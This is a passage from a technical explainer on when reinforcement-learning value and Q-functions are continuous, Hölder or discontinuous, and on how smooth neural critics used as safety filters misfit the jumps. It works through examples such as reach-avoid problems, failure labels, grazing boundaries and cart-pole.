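The later rewards therefore change the value by at most a constant times d^β. The earlier rewards add a term proportional to d and, if L exceeds 1/γ, another proportional to d^β. For Lipschitz rewards, there are three cases:

| Closed-loop constant | Guarantee for the value function |
|---|---|
| L below 1/γ | Lipschitz with constant L_r/(1 − γL) |
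| L equal to 1/γ | Hölder with any power below 1 |
| L above 1/γ | Hölder with power ln(1/γ)/ln L |

Harder and Peitz prove that the underlying bound is sharp in continuous time. They construct a system in which the state grows by a factor of L per unit of time until it reaches D, with a reward proportional to the state. For states any given distance apart, the largest difference in value equals the bound. For discrete steps, they study a system that raises a number between 0 and 1 to the power 1.5 at each step, and find that the bound is close to the true largest difference at γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. A much better bound therefore can't be derived from L, γ, D and L_r alone, although a particular system may have a far smoother value function.

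For L = 1.15, the power is about 0.75 at γ = 0.9 and 0.07 at γ = 0.99. (Maran and colleagues, who prove a similar theorem, print 0.72 for the first case, but their formula gives 0.754.) The next table lists the clipped system's value at three distances to the right of 0, as a percentage of its maximum value, which occurs at state 1. The value at 0 is 0.

| Distance from 0 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
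|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 77% |
| 0.0001 | 0.018% | 0.34% | 55% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00018% | 0.011% | 40% |

At γ = 0.99, the value function is continuous, but moving one millionth away from 0 raises the value to 40% of its maximum. If all the constants in the Hölder bound are 1, the bound allows the value to change by 0.01 over a distance of about 10⁻²⁸. The clipped system changes almost this sharply, since its value falls to 1% of the maximum only within about 10⁻²⁸ of 0. If the state is a position in metres, that distance is about ten trillion times smaller than a proton. No sensor could detect it and no set of test points could be that dense, so continuity doesn't help in practice here.

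The discount factor sets how long a gap can grow before later rewards stop counting. With γ = 0.9, most of the weight is on roughly the next 10 steps, and a gap that grows by 15% per step becomes 4 times as large over that period. With γ = 0.99, the period is roughly 100 steps, and the gap can become over a million times as large. Safety analysis usually needs the longer period, because a failure may happen many steps after the action that made it unavoidable.

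### Value functions that are jagged everywhere

In the clipped system, the slope is unbounded only at 0, so an analyst who knew about that state could treat the region around it separately and use a Lipschitz bound elsewhere. This is impossible for some chaotic systems. Harder and Peitz give the example of the logistic map, in which the state x is between 0 and 1, the next state is 4x(1 − x) and the reward is x. A theorem of Yamaguti and Hata (1983) implies that its value function has no derivative at any state if γ is at least 0.5. A Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere, so this value function is not Lipschitz on any interval. It is still Hölder continuous, and the map's Lipschitz constant of 4 gives an exponent of 0.5 at γ = 0.5 and 0.16 at γ = 0.8.

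Some reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy by following the derivative of the Q-function with respect to the action. The critic always provides this derivative. Harder and Peitz point out that the true Q-function may not have one, although adding Gaussian noise at every step can give it one.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, study how the total discounted cost from a fixed starting state varies with the policy's parameters. Instead of a worst-case constant L, they use the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the long-run rate at which nearby trajectories separate (a small gap grows roughly as e^(λt)). They prove that if λ exceeds ln(1/γ), both the value function and the total cost are Hölder continuous with exponent ln(1/γ)/λ. The total cost can then be fractal, meaning jagged at every scale, in which case the gradient that gradient-based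 algorithms need does not exist.

They tested this on three simulated control tasks. The policies were small neural networks with random initial weights, and each total cost was the sum of the first 1,000 discounted terms. To measure smoothness, they sampled many weights around the initial ones and plotted the variance of the total cost against the spread of the weights on logarithmic axes. The slope is about 2 for an ordinary Lipschitz function and lower for a rougher one. At γ = 0.9, the slope was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated a Hölder power of about 0.43. If the theoretical formula is exact there, gaps grow by about 28% per step, and the power at γ = 0.99 would be about 0.04. For a one-legged hopping robot, the cost along a line through the space of weights was almost straight at γ = 0.8 but jagged at γ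 = 0.99.

These experiments cannot prove that a derivative does not exist. As Wang and colleagues note, the total cost is smooth if the dynamics are differentiable and the number of time steps is finite, as it was in the simulations. The experiments do show that the total cost can change very steeply at the scales tested, with steps as small as 10⁻⁷ for the two pendulums. The policies were randomly initialised, and a trained policy that stabilises the system could have a much smoother value function. A follow-up paper, *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025), states that the Lyapunov exponent is typically positive in many continuous-control tasks. But the power falls below 1 only if this exponent exceeds ln(1/γ), which is about 0.105 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

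### Using a Hölder bound in learning

A Hölder bound can still be useful when the power is not too small. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) proves such a bound for the optimal value function and Q-function without assuming anything about a policy. If the expected rewards are bounded, and the rewards and dynamics are Lipschitz on average over the noise, both functions are Hölder continuous with any power α in (0, 1] for which γL_p^α < 1. Some positive α always satisfies this condition, because L_p^α approaches 1 as α approaches 0.

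They use the theorem to explain how a controller can perform well even when its estimate of the Q-function is fairly inaccurate. In their setting, the dynamics are known, but the controller has to learn the distribution of a random quantity, such as customer demand, from n samples. The error in the estimated Q-function shrinks in proportion to n^(−½). But the controller only compares actions, so an error that is almost the same for neighbouring actions does little harm. The Hölder theorem helps prove that the error has this property, provided that small changes in the action cause small changes in the probabilities of the next states.

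The controller's regret, here the expected loss in a single run, then falls faster than n^(−½), by an amount that depends on the Hölder power q of the error as a function of the action. If the true Q-function falls off at least quadratically around the best action in every state, the regret is at most proportional to n^(−1/(2 − q)). With q = 1 this is n^(−1), so ten times as many samples reduce the bound tenfold. With q = 0.07 it is about n^(−0.52), barely faster than n^(−½).

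In both worked examples, stock control and the allocation of service capacity between queues, taking the same action in two different states never moves those states further apart. The optimal value function is therefore Lipschitz for every γ below 1 if the rewards are Lipschitz, a guarantee one cannot expect for a falling robot.

### Premises that rule out a jump

The value function of a fixed policy, defined as a discounted sum of rewards, cannot jump if all of these conditions hold:

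- The reward is a Lipschitz function of the state and action.
- The dynamics are Lipschitz in the state and action. If they are random, this applies to the next-state distribution, measured by Wasserstein distance.
- The policy is Lipschitz.
- The state and action spaces are bounded.
- The discount factor is below 1.

The Q-function cannot jump either, because the theorem of Maran and colleagues covers both it and the value function. The theorem holds for Lipschitz constants of any size, which affect only the Hölder exponent and the constant in the bound. Reach-avoid values use minima and maxima instead of a sum, so they need a separate theorem.

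The premise about the policy excludes many practical controllers. For example, if a robot passes an obstacle on the left from one state and on the right from a neighbouring state, the two routes can have very different returns. The optimal value function does not need this premise, but it does need Grover and colleagues' condition that the available actions do not change abruptly between nearby states.

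The premise about the discount factor is also essential. In the clipped system, multiplying the value by 1 − γ keeps its maximum at 1 for every discount factor γ. As γ approaches 1, this rescaled value approaches 1 at every positive state and −1 at every negative state, but stays 0 at 0. The limit therefore jumps at 0, even though the rescaled value is continuous for each γ below 1.

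## What makes a true value function jump?

Each premise in the list above rules out one way for a value function to jump. Without them, it can jump because there is no discounting, because the reward, the dynamics or the policy is discontinuous, or because the score depends on when the system first touches a boundary. An unbounded state space causes a different problem, since it can make the return infinite. Without clipping, the system that multiplies its state by 1.15 has an infinite return at every positive state when γ is 0.9, and a return of 0 at state 0.

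### No discounting

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, give a reach-avoid problem in one dimension that has no other cause. The next state is:

x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d)

The control u lies between −1 and 1, and the worst-case disturbance d lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The target is every state below −1, and every state at or below −2 is a failure. The target function is r(x) = −(x + 1) and the margin is x + 2, both clipped to between −10 and 10. The dynamics, the target function and the margin are all Lipschitz.

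To the right of the target, the controller does best with u = −1 and the disturbance does most harm with d = 0.5. The next state is then 1.01x − 0.005, which can be rewritten as:

x′ − 0.5 = 1.01(x − 0.5)

The distance from 0.5 therefore grows by 1% per step. A system that starts just left of 0.5 drifts left until it enters the target, while one that starts just right of 0.5 drifts right forever. A system that starts at exactly 0.5 stays there.

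The undiscounted value scores each moment on the trajectory by the smaller of r at that moment and the worst margin up to then, and takes the highest score. A trajectory that moves left scores highest near the state −1.5, where r and the margin are both 0.5. A trajectory that starts at exactly 0.5 has an r of −1.5, which never improves. The value therefore drops from about 0.5 to −1.5 at that starting state.

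| Starting state | Steps to reach the target | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 504 | about 0.5 |
| 0.4999 | 967 | about 0.5 |
| 0.499999 | 1,430 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | never | −1.5 |

Starting a hundred times closer to 0.5 adds about 463 steps, but an undiscounted value does not depend on how long the system takes. (The same paper proposes a discounted value that is Lipschitz when γ is small enough.)

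The Q-function that a filter uses to compare actions has the same jump. At x = 0.499, any u below −0.899 keeps the next state left of 0.5 for every disturbance, so Q is about 0.5. For any larger u, the disturbance can push the system to 0.5 or beyond, and Q is −1.499.

The undiscounted Bellman equation does not determine the value to the right of the jump. A function that equals the true value to the left of 0.5 and 0.4 everywhere else also solves the equation, because each state with the value 0.4 can pass to another such state, and the equation does not require the system ever to reach the target. Yet this function is positive at states from which the controller cannot guarantee reaching the target. Li and colleagues give a similar false solution and point out that its positive region need not match the set of states that can reach the target safely.

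A true value function can jump in the same way when the problem has no target. One example is the clipped system from the previous section with a margin of x + 0.5. From 0 or any positive state, the worst margin is the starting margin, which is at least 0.5, but from any negative state, however close to 0, the system ends at −1, where the margin is −0.5.

An undiscounted value function does not always jump, however. The braking car's value, d − v²/(2b), is undiscounted and changes gradually. A car that starts one centimetre too close to the wall overshoots by one centimetre, because nearby trajectories have only a few seconds to separate before the car stops. The jumps above depend on an unstable balance point, from which nearby trajectories have unlimited time to separate.

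### Rewards and labels that jump

Engineers often have no margin function, only a label that marks each state as a failure or not. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained an early safety critic from such labels. With I(s) equal to 1 at a failure and 0 elsewhere, the Q-function satisfies:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × expected Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The result is the probability that the policy will fail, with later failures discounted. The critic first trained in a setting where failures were tolerable, such as a simulation. Then, while a robot learned a new task, the critic excluded any action whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold.

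If nothing is random, this Q-function takes only the values 0, 1, γ, γ² and so on, because a failure k steps away is worth γᵏ. The positive values are isolated, so the function must jump somewhere unless it is constant. This is true for every γ between 0 and 1.

The largest jump is often at the edge of the safe set. Suppose the braking car travels at 10 metres per second and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. From 10 metres away, the car stops just in time under full braking, and the risk is 0. From very slightly closer, it hits the wall about 20 steps later, and the risk is 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 for γ = 0.99. With the signed distance as margin, the undiscounted value would change only by the small difference in starting distance. The jump comes entirely from the label, because the physics is the same whichever way the value is defined.

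Other discontinuous scores behave similarly. If an episode ends with +1 for success and −1 for failure, an undiscounted value can jump by 2. The value can also jump when the margin function is a classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe".

Some designers want the value function to jump. In the first section, discounting almost erased a penalty of 100 for a collision 60 steps away. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) counteracts this with a penalty that grows over time. The controller receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each step outside the failure set, with higher rewards further from the set. Entering the set at step t incurs a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)). Discounting multiplies this penalty by γᵗ, so its value at the start of the episode is always 1/(1 − γ), which is more than the total discounted reward collected before entry.

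The value is therefore positive if the controller can avoid failure and at most −γᵀ/(1 − γ) if it cannot, where T is the maximum length of an episode. For γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the values of the two groups of states differ by at least 36.6. An action that makes failure unavoidable has a negative Q-value, so the switching filter blocks it.

In theory, the threshold should therefore be 0, but Sue and colleagues needed much higher ones for their trained critics. On a simulated car, they chose 67.38 after a search over settings. The filtered controller completed every test episode safely, with an average return of 7.1, while the unfiltered one had an average return of 46.4 but was safe in under 2% of episodes. A soft robotic limb needed a threshold of 90 to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. A poor fit at the jump may explain these high thresholds, but the limb's may also reflect errors in the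 simulator used to train its critic, which were typically about 15 degrees.

### Contact, impact and switching

Discontinuous dynamics can separate two neighbouring states in a single step. Suppose a puck slides towards the tip of a wedge, with a hole on the left and flat ground on the right. A puck that arrives a micrometre left of the tip goes into the hole, while one that arrives a micrometre to the right misses it. The pucks separate at once however small the gap between them, so discounting scales the difference in value by a fixed factor but does not reduce it to 0 as the gap shrinks. Near an unstable balance point, by contrast, a smaller initial gap takes longer to grow, so discounting gives the eventual difference less weight.

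An impact does not always make the value function jump. A ball dropped on a flat floor reverses its velocity instantly, so two balls dropped from slightly different heights briefly move in opposite directions. Their heights stay close throughout, so a value based on height does not jump.

A controller may also be able to compensate for a switch in the dynamics. *A Bellman approach for regional optimal control problems in R^N* (2013) studies systems that obey one set of dynamics on one side of a plane and a different set on the other, like a vehicle that moves from road to sand. It defines two value functions, which satisfy different conditions on the plane. The analysis first has to allow for jumps in both, and then proves that both are continuous. Intuitively, this can happen because a controller that can cross the plane quickly in either direction can soon get from one state to its neighbour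 on the other side, so their values cannot differ much. By contrast, nothing can steer the puck back once it has hit the wedge.

### Policies that switch

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and its task policy takes the quicker route. The left route stays at least 1 metre from everything, and the right route comes within 0.2 metres of a wall. If the two routes take equally long from the centre line, the policy goes left from one side of the line and right from the other. The policy's worst margin therefore jumps between 1 metre and 0.2 metres at the line, although the travel time changes continuously there.

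The value under the best available control has no jump there, because a controller that maximised the margin would go left from both sides. Further to the right, it might switch to the right-hand route, but only where the two routes were equally safe, which gives the value function a corner. A policy that is optimal for one objective can therefore have a continuous value for that objective and a discontinuous value for another. This matters whenever a critic scores the safety of a policy trained for a different objective.

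A switching safety filter changes the action abruptly where the Q-value crosses the threshold, so the combined controller is discontinuous even if the original policy was not. Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic to predict the failures of the policy that the critic itself restricts, so the true Q-function can jump because of both the failure labels and the excluded actions.

### Trajectories that graze a boundary

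Some scores depend on an exit time, the moment when the system first leaves a given region. Bayraktar, Song and Yang (2009), in *On the Continuity of Stochastic Exit Time Control Problems*, show that such a score can jump even when the motion is smooth and nobody makes any choices. In their example, a point that starts at height x at time 0 has this height at time s:

x + 1 − (s − 1)²

The point moves like a thrown ball, rising until time 1 and then falling. The value is how long it stays strictly between heights −1 and 1, up to a limit of 2. If the point starts at height x = 0.01, it reaches height 1 after 0.9 time units, and if it starts at x = 0.0001, after 0.99. From x = 0, it just touches height 1 at time 1, which ends the count. From x = −0.0001, it peaks at 0.9999, then falls and stays between the bounds until the limit. The value jumps from 1 to 2 as x drops below 0. The full example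 allows any starting time t, and for t up to 1 the value jumps along the curve x = 2t − t².

The discounted value also jumps here, because the two exit times stay one unit apart however close the starting heights are. The worst margin does not jump if the margin is the distance below the ceiling, because its lowest value along the trajectory is then −x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A critic trained to predict the time until failure may therefore have to fit a jump that is absent from the worst margin.

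Grazing also occurs in "Car on the Hill", a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley by rolling back and forth. In the version in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011), the track runs from −1 to 1, each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the discount factor γ is 0.75. The car receives 100 for reaching the top on the right at a speed of at most 3, and 0 otherwise. Suppose running off the left end ends the attempt. A car rolling left at just the right speed stops at the end of the track and can still climb the hill, while a slightly faster one runs off and scores 0. A small discount factor can make this jump hard to notice. If the climb succeeds on the 20th step, the jump is only 100 × 0.75¹⁹ = 0.42, but with γ = 0.99 it would be 83.

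A standard way to rule out grazing is to require that, at every point on the boundary, some control drives the system outwards at a positive speed. A trajectory that reaches the boundary can then cross it immediately. *Representation of Weak Solutions of Convex Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations on Infinite Horizon* (Basco, 2022) describes the opposite condition, introduced by Soner for systems that must remain inside a region. It requires that some control points inwards at every point on the boundary. Safety problems usually violate Soner's condition, since a car that reaches the wall at speed has no action that would turn it back. If they satisfied it, the safe set would normally include every state that was not already a failure, and a safety filter would have little to do.

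### How a jumping function can solve the control equation

In discrete time, a value function with a jump can satisfy the Bellman equation, because the equation relates the value at one state to the values at possible next states and does not involve slopes. The value function in the first example satisfies the equation exactly at every state, including 0.5. A small Bellman error in a critic is therefore not evidence that the true value function is continuous.

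In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which contains the gradient of the value function. That gradient does not exist at a corner or a jump. Crandall, Evans and Lions dealt with corners by introducing viscosity solutions, which replace the missing gradient with the gradients of smooth functions that touch the value function from above or below at that point. The equation becomes two inequalities, one for functions touching from above and one for functions touching from below. At the corner of |x|, lines with any slope from −1 to 1 touch from below, and no smooth function touches from above. Where the value function is differentiable, both inequalities apply to the same gradient and together are equivalent to the original equation.

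Ishii extended the definition to functions that jump by using two envelopes. *Bounded-From-Below Solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation for Optimal Control Problems*, which treats exit-time problems, defines the lower envelope at a point as the lowest value that the function approaches there, and the upper envelope as the highest. For the thrown point at x = 0, these are 1 and 2. A function that jumps counts as a solution if its upper envelope satisfies the inequality for functions that touch from above and its lower envelope satisfies the inequality for functions that touch from below.

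Basco notes that this definition does not ensure a unique solution. For example, if every constant function solves an equation, then the function that is 1 at rational numbers and 0 at all other numbers also counts as a solution, because its envelopes are the constants 1 and 0. Yet this function jumps everywhere.

Barron, Frankowska and Jensen developed a stricter definition for problems in which the controller minimises a cost. It uses only the functions that touch from below, but requires the equation to hold with equality for their gradients. *Reduction of lower semicontinuous solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations* (2021) proves that any solution of this type is the value function if it equals its own lower envelope and the equation meets certain regularity conditions. The final cost may jump. Under those conditions, the equation therefore determines where the value function jumps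 and by how much.

The theorem covers problems with a single controller, where the equation is convex in the gradient. Adding a worst-case disturbance generally removes this convexity, so the theorem does not directly apply to reach-avoid problems with an adversary.

### Jumps and very steep slopes

A broken premise does not always cause a jump. In the gambler's problem, a player tries to reach a goal by betting any part of their capital on each of a series of coin flips. The problem can be undiscounted, and the reward is all or nothing, so the value is the probability of reaching the goal under the best betting strategy. *The Gambler’s Problem and Beyond* (2020) shows that the value function is a generalised Cantor function, a continuous curve whose derivative is either zero or infinite. For example, if the player wins each flip with probability 0.4 and the goal is 1, the value when their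 capital is 2⁻ⁿ short of the goal is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. The average slope from there to the goal is 1.2ⁿ, which grows without limit as n increases, but the gap in value is 0.6ⁿ, which shrinks to 0.

A time limit can turn a jump into a steep slope. If the reach-avoid example ends after N steps, its value is continuous, with a slope of about 1.01ᴺ just left of 0.5. The slope is about 2.7 for N = 100 and 21,000 for N = 1,000. In the second case, the value falls from about 0.5 to −1.5 within a distance of 0.0001. Beyond about 3,800 steps, the whole fall fits between two neighbouring double-precision numbers. It would then look the same as a jump in simulation, but a proof that required only some finite Lipschitz constant would still hold.

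### Which jumps survive random noise

Random noise smooths a value function by averaging over possible next states. If the value drops by 2 at some point and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shifts each next state, the slope of the expected next value is at most about 80. This averaging is why, as Harder and Peitz explain, adding noise to a system can make its value function differentiable.

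A worst-case disturbance can move a jump without smoothing it, because it doesn't average over outcomes. Without a disturbance, the value in the reach-avoid example jumps at the unstable balance point, which is at 1. Adding the disturbance moves the jump to 0.5. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per step replaces the disturbance, the probability of reaching the target falls gradually, from 98% at a starting state of about 0.986 to 2% at about 1.014.

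Bayraktar and colleagues prove a similar result for grazing. Under some regularity conditions, the value is continuous if, at every boundary point, either some control drives the system outwards or noise acts across the boundary. With such noise, a path that touches the boundary crosses it immediately, so it almost never touches without leaving. They add noise to the thrown point that acts at the ceiling only after time ½. Before time 1, the point's own motion carries it outwards at the ceiling, so at least one of the two conditions always holds and the jump disappears.

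The table assumes that independent Gaussian noise shifts every next state in all directions, and that the value is an expectation or a probability.

| Cause of the jump | What remains with noise |
|---|---|
| No discounting | No jump at an unstable balance point |
| Failure labels | No jump at the edge of the safe set, but one can remain at the edge of the failure set |
| Discontinuous dynamics | A jump can remain in both the value function and the Q-function |
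| Discontinuous policy | A jump can remain in the value function, but not in the Q-function |
| Grazing a boundary | No jump inside the region |

Failure labels can still cause a jump at the edge of the failure set, because the noise affects only later states and the current state's label is certain. The risk is 1 just inside the set and can be well below 1 just outside it.

Discontinuous dynamics can still make the value jump when there is noise, because the noise enters after the dynamics switch. Two neighbouring states on opposite sides of the switch still have next states centred on different points, and the expected values there can differ. At the wedge, noise in the puck's approach would smooth the value at earlier states, but not at states from which the puck hits the wedge on the next step.

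A discontinuous policy can make the value function jump because neighbouring states lead to different actions. The Q-function takes the current action as an input, so the policy affects it only through later steps, and the noise averages over those steps. The true Q-function is therefore continuous if the reward and the dynamics are.

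## What happens when a smooth network is fitted to a jump?

A critic built from ordinary network layers is Lipschitz whatever its training target, so it cannot reproduce a jump exactly. The resulting error depends largely on the size of the jump, the critic's Lipschitz constant and the balance of the training data. These factors also help determine whether the error makes unsafe states look safe.

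### The smallest possible error

Suppose the true value function V jumps by J, and let g be any continuous function, such as a critic. Choose a state x on the high side of the jump and a state y on the low side, so close together that V changes by almost J between them and g hardly changes. The errors of g at the two states have to make up the difference:

error at x + error at y ≥ change in V − change in g

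The right-hand side approaches J as x and y get closer to each other, so the largest error near the jump is at least J/2. If V jumps from +1 to −1, every continuous critic has errors next to the jump that are at least 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

A larger network does not help. Universal approximation theorems guarantee that a large enough network can match a target to any accuracy everywhere, but only if the target is continuous. *Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Q-Networks* (2025) proves such a result for Q-functions under the explicit assumption that the optimal Q-function is continuous.

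A Lipschitz bound also spreads the error over a region. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L and is accurate to within e at one state on each side of the jump. Between those two states g has to fall by at least J − 2e, which takes a distance of at least:

(J − 2e)/L

With J = 2, e = 0.1 and L = 2.5, this transition band is at least 1.8/2.5 = 0.72 wide. If the state is a position in metres, the critic is wrong by more than 0.1 across at least 72 centimetres. Raising L to 250 can narrow the band to 7.2 millimetres, but the largest error is still at least 1.

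### Why the average error can look good

Training usually minimises the mean squared error over the recorded states, and few of those states lie in a narrow band around the jump. Let V step from +1 to −1, and let g be a straight ramp of slope L centred on the jump. The error is 1 at the jump and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/L on either side, so the squared error integrates to 2/(3L). The table shows this squared error averaged over a range of states of length 10.

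| L | Width of the ramp | Mean squared error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.027 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.0027 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.008 | 0.00027 | 1 |

The largest error can also be close to J instead of J/2 if a steep network puts the step in slightly the wrong place, because the network is then wrong by the full jump between the step's true and fitted positions. Morrow, Penwarden and colleagues (2025) found this in *SUPN* when they compared several kinds of network on step functions. In one run, a deep network passed through every training point but misplaced the step between two of them, and its largest error on a finer test grid was 4. The networks also produced narrow spikes beside the jumps. These spikes were absent at the training points and added very little to the mean squared error. On a continuous test function, the errors on the training and test grids were almost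 the same. Morrow and colleagues conclude that the worst-case error on a step function cannot converge to zero, because the training data do not show exactly where the jump is.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization*, argue that many environments violate the Lipschitz condition at only a tiny share of states, and that one can study a smooth approximation instead if it introduces negligible bias. Their example is a racing game that gives a large reward whenever the car reaches a new tile of the track. The argument is reasonable for bounding expected cost, which is their purpose, because an average gives little weight to rare states. In a safety problem, however, the states that violate the condition may be the edge of the safe set, where a safety filter makes its decisions and where a controller that keeps pushing against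 the filter spends much of its time.

Xu and colleagues also use a weaker condition, which they call approximate Lipschitzness:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance from x to y + 2ε

If f jumps by J, then ε must be at least J/2, which follows from letting x and y approach the jump from opposite sides. For a jump from +1 to −1, the extra term 2ε is therefore at least 2, the width of the whole range of values. So if one state has the value +1, the bound still allows its neighbours to have any value in that range.

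### When the error favours danger

The direction of the error depends partly on how much data lies on each side of the jump. Let V be +1 at safe states, where x is negative, and −1 at unsafe states, where x is positive. Suppose the data are spread evenly within each side but k times as dense on the safe side, and training finds the L-Lipschitz function g with the smallest squared error.

Let c be the value of g at the jump. Given c, the best fit rises to +1 on the safe side and falls to −1 on the unsafe side as steeply as L allows, since no other L-Lipschitz function with that value at the jump is closer to V at any state. On the safe side, the error starts at 1 − c and shrinks to 0 at rate L, so its square adds up to (1 − c)³/(3L). The unsafe side contributes (1 + c)³/(3L). The total, weighted by the amount of data, is:

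(k(1 − c)³ + (1 + c)³)/(3L)

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives (1 + c)² = k(1 − c)², and therefore:

c = (√k − 1)/(√k + 1)

With four times as much safe data as unsafe data, c = 1/3, and the fit crosses zero at c/L = 1/(3L) inside the unsafe side, or 0.133 for L = 2.5. A filter with a threshold of zero would accept every state in this strip, although failure is unavoidable from all of them. With 100 times as much safe data, the strip is 0.327 wide. If the unsafe data are denser, the crossing moves into the safe side, and the filter is too cautious.

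Raising the threshold to c would move the boundary back to the right place. But c depends on the mix of data near each part of the boundary, which a designer rarely knows. That mix can also change during training, because a controller collects fewer unsafe examples as it gets better at avoiding failure.

The fit at the jump also depends on the two true values. In general, it equals their midpoint plus (J/2) × (√k − 1)/(√k + 1). In the earlier reach-avoid example, the value falls from about 0.5 to −1.5, so the midpoint is −0.5. If the value is roughly constant on each side, the fit is too cautious unless the safe data are more than nine times as dense as the unsafe data.

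### Slope estimates that keep growing

If V jumps, an estimate of its Lipschitz constant based on the steepest slope between two samples keeps growing as more data is collected, because more data produces closer pairs across the jump. Two samples a distance h apart on opposite sides of a jump of size J have a slope of about J/h. With J = 2, the slope is about 20 for samples 0.1 apart and 2,000 for samples 0.001 apart.

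Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, argue that jumps are the norm when the reward comes from reaching a goal. In their example, a swimmer moves against a current and receives a reward on arrival. The discounted value looks like a staircase, with a jump wherever the number of steps needed to reach the goal increases by one.

They propose measuring the slope only between points at least α apart, and call the largest such slope L_α. For a staircase with steps 0.1 wide and 0.1 high, the overall slope is 1 and L_α is:

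| Minimum distance α | L_α |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100 |

Unlike the ordinary Lipschitz constant, L_α is finite for every bounded function, and samples spaced about α apart can give an upper bound on it. But its guarantee is weaker at short range, where values at arbitrarily close points may still differ by up to 2αL_α, which is 0.4 for this staircase at α = 0.1.

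The covering argument extends test results to nearby states. If it uses an estimated slope, it can certify unsafe states without any warning. An evenly spaced grid can miss a narrow unsafe pocket, just as it can miss the fine zigzags described earlier. If every sample has the value +1, the estimated slope is 0 and the argument certifies every state, including the unsafe ones. Random sampling has the same weakness in higher dimensions. In six dimensions, a cubic pocket with sides of 0.1 fills a millionth of the unit cube, and a million random samples have a 37% chance of missing it.

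The argument can fail even when there are samples on both sides of the jump. Suppose two neighbouring samples a distance h apart have values +1 (safe) and −1 (unsafe). The estimated Lipschitz constant is then 2/h, so the safe sample appears to certify every state within 1/(2/h) = h/2 of it. But the jump could be anywhere between the samples, and if it is just beyond the safe one, nearly all the certified states in the direction of the unsafe sample are unsafe.

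### How training carries the error to earlier states

Bootstrapping, which trains a critic on its own estimates for the next state, can spread errors from states near a jump to states far from it.

Suppose every action from a state s leads into the strip just beyond the edge of the safe set, where the critic outputs 0.2 instead of −1. The system will fail from s, but if the margin at s is positive, the discounted safety equation gives s a positive target. The next round of training fits the critic to that target, so s is labeled safe and the error spreads to states that lead to s. The maximum over actions makes this worse because one overestimated action is enough to raise the target.

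The affected region can also grow. If the dynamics halve the distance between neighbouring states at each step, the states that lead into a strip 0.133 wide form a strip 0.267 wide. If the dynamics move neighbouring states apart, the strip gets narrower at earlier states, but each new fit can blur the jump again.

Discounting limits the total error, but not by much. If each round of fitting adds an error of at most ε, then:

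new error ≤ γ × old error + ε

In the long run, the error is at most ε/(1 − γ). Failure labels or discontinuous dynamics can make the targets themselves jump from +1 to −1, in which case ε is at least 1. For γ = 0.99, the bound is then at least 100, which is too large to be useful for values between −1 and +1. The actual error may be far smaller, but we can't conclude that from this argument.

### A true Q-function that a network could not fit

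In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, presented at the ESANN conference on neural networks in April 2025, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues tested how much of the trouble comes from bootstrapping. Their task was cart-pole, in which a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The reward is 1 when the pole is upright and the cart is centred, and it falls as the pole's angle or the cart's position approaches its limit.

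They recorded 20,000 transitions under a random policy. In each iteration, they trained a network with 64 hidden units to approximate the Q-function of the previous iteration's policy, and then let the new policy choose the action with the higher Q-value. A policy counted as successful if it balanced the pole for at least 5,000 steps from 1,000 starting states. They compared three sources of training targets:

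| Source of the targets | Iterations with a successful policy |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 3.8% |
| Simulated trajectories from a learned model | 23.1% |
| Simulated trajectories from the true dynamics | 28% |

Most of the improvement came from removing bootstrapping. But even with almost exact targets, 72% of iterations produced no successful policy. Wissmann and colleagues then saved the targets and retrained the network on them from 100 random initialisations. The resulting policies varied widely in quality, and neither training error nor validation error predicted which ones would work.

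To find the cause, they computed the true Q-values at 10,000 pole angles, with the cart centred and all velocities zero. Neighbouring angles often had very different values, although the simulation was deterministic. The network's output roughly averaged these values, so it could rank the two actions wrongly. In one run, the policy from iteration 18 balanced the pole from every starting state, and the policy from iteration 19 failed completely. Making the policy act at random 5% of the time reduced the jumps but did not remove them.

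The same pattern appeared for a policy that always pushes left. That policy never switches, so switching cannot explain its jumps. They more likely occur because the episode ends when the pole falls too far. As with the swimmer, the number of steps is a whole number, so a tiny change in the starting angle can add or remove a final reward of about 0.5.

On a grid of 10,000 angles, a true jump looks the same as a very steep slope. A larger network might also have captured more of the structure, and the Q-function was a sum of rewards rather than a worst margin. The retraining experiment is still a warning for safety critics because it shows that networks with similar average errors can produce very different behaviour.

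### Slow learning of high frequencies

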